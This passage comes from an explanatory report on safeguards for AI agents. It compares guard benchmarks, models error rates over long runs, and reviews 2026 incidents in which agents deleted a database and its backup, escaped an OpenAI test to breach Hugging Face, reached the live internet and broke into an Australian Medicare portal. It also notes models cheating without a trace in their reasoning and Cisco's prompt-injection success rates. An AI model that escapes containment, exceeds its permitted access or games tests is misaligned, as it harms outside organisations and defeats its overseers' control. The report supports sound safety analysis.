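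More reasoning did not help models catch dangerous actions. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, was among the most accurate models overall but caught only 26 to 51 per cent of high-risk actions. Larger size helped only a little. Qwen2.5-VL caught 22 to 26 per cent with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 14 to 22 per cent with 7 billion.

Training on labelled examples made a much larger difference. The 7-billion-parameter model went from catching 20 per cent of high-risk actions to 76 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 37 to 80 per cent. It did best on new websites of a familiar kind, where it caught 90 per cent, and worst on social and entertainment sites, where it caught 67 per cent. Its training had left out social and entertainment sites. Zheng and colleagues consider even the improved figures too low for serious use, because a guardrail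 that catches 95 per cent of risky actions still lets through one in 20.

WebGuard's results are out of date as a measure of the best models, because the ones it tested have all since had several successors. *StepGuard* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, though with different tests, which measure how accurately guards judge single steps and whole trajectories.

| Guard | Accuracy on single steps | Accuracy on whole trajectories |
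|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small general model | 79.3% | 70.5% |
| TS-Guard, trained to check tool calls | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| AgentDoG, trained from Qwen3-4B | 52.5% | 74.1% |

A specialised guard could still match GPT-5.4 at judging single steps, which the guard was trained to do. On whole trajectories, where a judge has to follow what happened over many steps, GPT-5.4 was about 9 points ahead of the best of the others. The newer general models have overtaken the small trained guards on this harder task. GPT-5.4's lead over specialised guards was even wider in *PreAct-Bench*.

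### What makes a good guard

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which skills make a model good at this work. Their benchmark, TraceSafe-Bench, contains over 1,000 agent runs with 12 kinds of risk, including prompt injection, privacy leaks, invented facts and mismatched tool descriptions. They tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guardrails partway through the runs.

*Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, by copilot-autogent, reports that a guard's accuracy rose with its skill at reading structured data, such as the nested lists of names and values that agents use to send requests to tools. The correlation was 0.79, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.63 with a coding benchmark and almost none with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

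These correlations rest on 20 models at most, so the true value of the first could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.9. They also don't prove that teaching a model to read structured data would make it a better guard. The explanation is plausible, though, because a guard that misreads which field of a request holds the recipient's address cannot notice that the address is wrong, however well it refuses harmful questions from users.

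General models consistently beat the specialised guardrails, and a model's design mattered more than its size. Accuracy held up over long runs and improved in later stages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the growing record of what the agent had done. A reviewer that reads the trajectory may therefore degrade less over long runs than the agent does.

TraceSafe weakens the contrast between safeguards and capability. When the safeguard is a language model, its quality depends heavily on that model's capability, so improvements in general models will improve the safeguards that use them. Meta's AlignmentCheck, for example, raised far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo when Abbasi and colleagues ran it with a newer model. The effectiveness of a network filter, however, does not depend on how capable the operator's model is.

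### Better models, longer runs

More capable models often behave better too. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment (how closely a model follows its developer's and users' intentions), but falls short of the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as substantially more capable than Opus 4.8 and as the company's most aligned yet on an automated audit. However, the card also reports that Opus 5 invents facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall, and that it surprised its testers by how often it stated answers confidently when it was unsure.

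Fewer errors per action need not mean fewer errors per run, because people give better agents longer tasks. Suppose an older agent takes 20 consequential actions in a run and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The expected number of harmful actions is

20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02

A newer agent makes one-fifth as many errors per action, but its runs are ten times as long:

200 × 1/5,000 = 0.04

In 1,000 runs, the older agent would be expected to propose 20 harmful actions and the newer one 40. If guardrails miss one in five, the number that get through rises from 4 to 8. To keep it at 4, the company would have to improve the guardrails to miss only one in ten.

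The doubling applies to each run, however, not each piece of work. If one long run replaces ten short ones, the company needs 100 long runs instead of 1,000 short ones, and the newer agent would propose 4 harmful actions instead of 20. Greater capability makes the same work safer in this example, and total harm rises only if the company uses the agent for more than five times as much work. Companies may well do so, since longer runs let them hand over jobs that agents could not do before.

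The example also assumes that every action carries the same risk. Vaughan (2026) describes GuardianAgentBench, a benchmark in which accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent on single-turn tasks to 51.2 per cent on seven-turn tasks. If each turn had carried the same independent risk of error as a single-turn task, accuracy would have dropped to about 26 per cent. Errors therefore accumulated more slowly than simple multiplication would suggest. The benchmark counts mistakes in using tools, most of which would do no lasting harm.

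Even very low rates matter at this scale. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get round a restriction, or to reach a service it had no right to, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the replies it checked. If the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent and replies were independent, a run of 200 replies would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing such an attempt. Anthropic found that the attempts served the user's task and no separate goal, so they were overeager actions in the sense used here.

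### Five incidents

Real incidents reveal which layer was missing when an agent did harm. The table covers five from 2026.

| Incident | Access the agents had | Missing layer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Control of a live database and the storage volume that held its backup | A backup out of the agent's reach | Loss of the database and that backup |
| Hugging Face | A way out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate | Isolation that held, and an early alarm | A breach of a platform used by AI developers worldwide |
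| Anthropic's security tests | The open internet, by mistake | Network isolation | Unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems |
| AISI's security test | The open internet, by design | Limits on what the agents could contact | Unauthorised action against real people and organisations |
| Medicare statistics portal | A network route to an Australian government site | Probably a limit on outgoing connections | Access to non-public files |

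The PocketOS case involved an ordinary coding agent and no attack. If the backup had been stored elsewhere, the company would still have lost its live database, but only until somebody restored it.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents in July. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cyber security tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the records in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main goal was to understand how the test would score them.

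Detection was also slow. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Monitoring that could stop a run within minutes could have ended the attack on its first day, though it would not have fixed the isolation.

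In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The same outside partner had built all four test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's public products. Anthropic then searched its records for other cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second check by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

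AISI had its own incident on 28 July. It was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the model developers' cyber classifiers.

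In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. The agent must have had a network connection to the portal, so a filter that allowed only approved destinations would have stopped it unless someone had approved the portal.

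### How far the incidents support the claim

An existing type of external control could have prevented or greatly reduced the harm in all five cases. Separate backups and network filters are standard practice. This is good evidence that such controls are worth having.

These incidents are weaker evidence that safeguards matter more than the model. An incident happens only when an agent takes a harmful action and nothing stops it, so every list of incidents will include both missing safeguards and models that acted badly. A network filter would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but so would a model that stopped when it realised it was attacking a real organisation. Such lists also leave out cases in which a model declined to exploit an open connection or a filter blocked an attack.

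AISI's incident is the closest to a comparison, because seven models worked on the same task with the same open connection. One model took most of the unauthorised actions, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a good deal once the external limits were gone.

Three of the five incidents, and perhaps the Medicare case, also happened during security tests, where people had asked models to attack something and had removed some of the models' protections. Such tests show what a capable agent may do when the safeguards around it fail. They provide little evidence of how often an agent given a routine task, such as summarising customer feedback, would break into a system.

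### The argument for putting external controls first

People who put external controls first argue that nobody can yet establish how a model will behave under pressure. Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested attacks on 15 models from five companies, using single prompts and longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports attack success rates of 2 to 65 per cent for single prompts and 8 to 88 per cent for conversations. The rate rose from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1 to 73.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

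Cisco also found that turning on the reasoning setting in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Cisco concludes that if no model withstands repeated attempts, the protection has to be outside the model. NVIDIA's testers reached a similar view after regularly talking their way past safeguards that depended on a model's judgement.

Cisco's figures may not predict harm from agents very well. The company tested models without the protections of a finished product, and measured how they respond to hostile conversations rather than what they do with real permissions. The 1,456 conversations also average fewer than 100 per model, so modest differences between models could be due to chance. These limitations don't undermine the basic point that a good single-prompt score is a poor guide to behaviour under sustained attack.

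External controls are also easier for the company running the feedback agent to change and test. It can remove the agent's access to outside email addresses and check that the block works the same day, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, and it may not learn for months whether a new version behaves better.

These controls can fail together, though. One partner's misconfiguration was a factor in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the agents had no second barrier outside the model. Controls also do little to prevent harm that an agent can cause using its legitimate permissions, so some protection has to come from the agent's own judgement or from a guard that shares many of its limitations.

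### The argument for putting alignment first

The case for starting with alignment is that a model that doesn't try to escape is safe even in a weak sandbox. AISI accepts that sandboxes and monitoring may be needed to prevent harm, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A model that does try to escape may therefore eventually defeat even a strong sandbox.

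AISI's results from December 2026 give this argument some support. It built a simulated company network with strong defences and asked three OpenAI models to take control of part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The defences stayed the same, and changing the model changed the result from failure to success.

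The defences were weaker than a real company's in some respects. No person or AI system was responding to the attacks, AISI had turned off one of Windows' usual protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models were also following instructions, so the test measured their ability to break in, not their willingness. Despite these limits, a company cannot assume that a barrier will contain this year's model because it contained last year's.

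Alignment also protects people who have no other safeguards. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that a company running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on its own computers wants reasonable alignment built in. The company may never install a classifier or a monitor.

It is difficult to verify that a model is aligned. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Models sometimes recognise tests, and the cheating that AISI found often left no trace in their written reasoning. Monitoring a model that seems aligned is therefore partly a way to find out whether it is.

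The developers who invest most in alignment do not rely on it alone. OpenAI says safeguards for a model with Astra's abilities must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model. Training the model to behave well addresses part of each problem. To determine which customers get full access and what an agent can reach while it works, developers also need controls that the model cannot change.

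The two positions differ most over agents that can defeat the controls around them. The feedback agent needs so few tools that its operator can restrict it tightly and check the result, whichever model it uses. An agent that administers the company's servers may need to change permissions, network rules and logs. Controls that depend on those systems then protect much less against it, so the operator must either keep some controls on separate systems that the agent cannot reach or trust the model.
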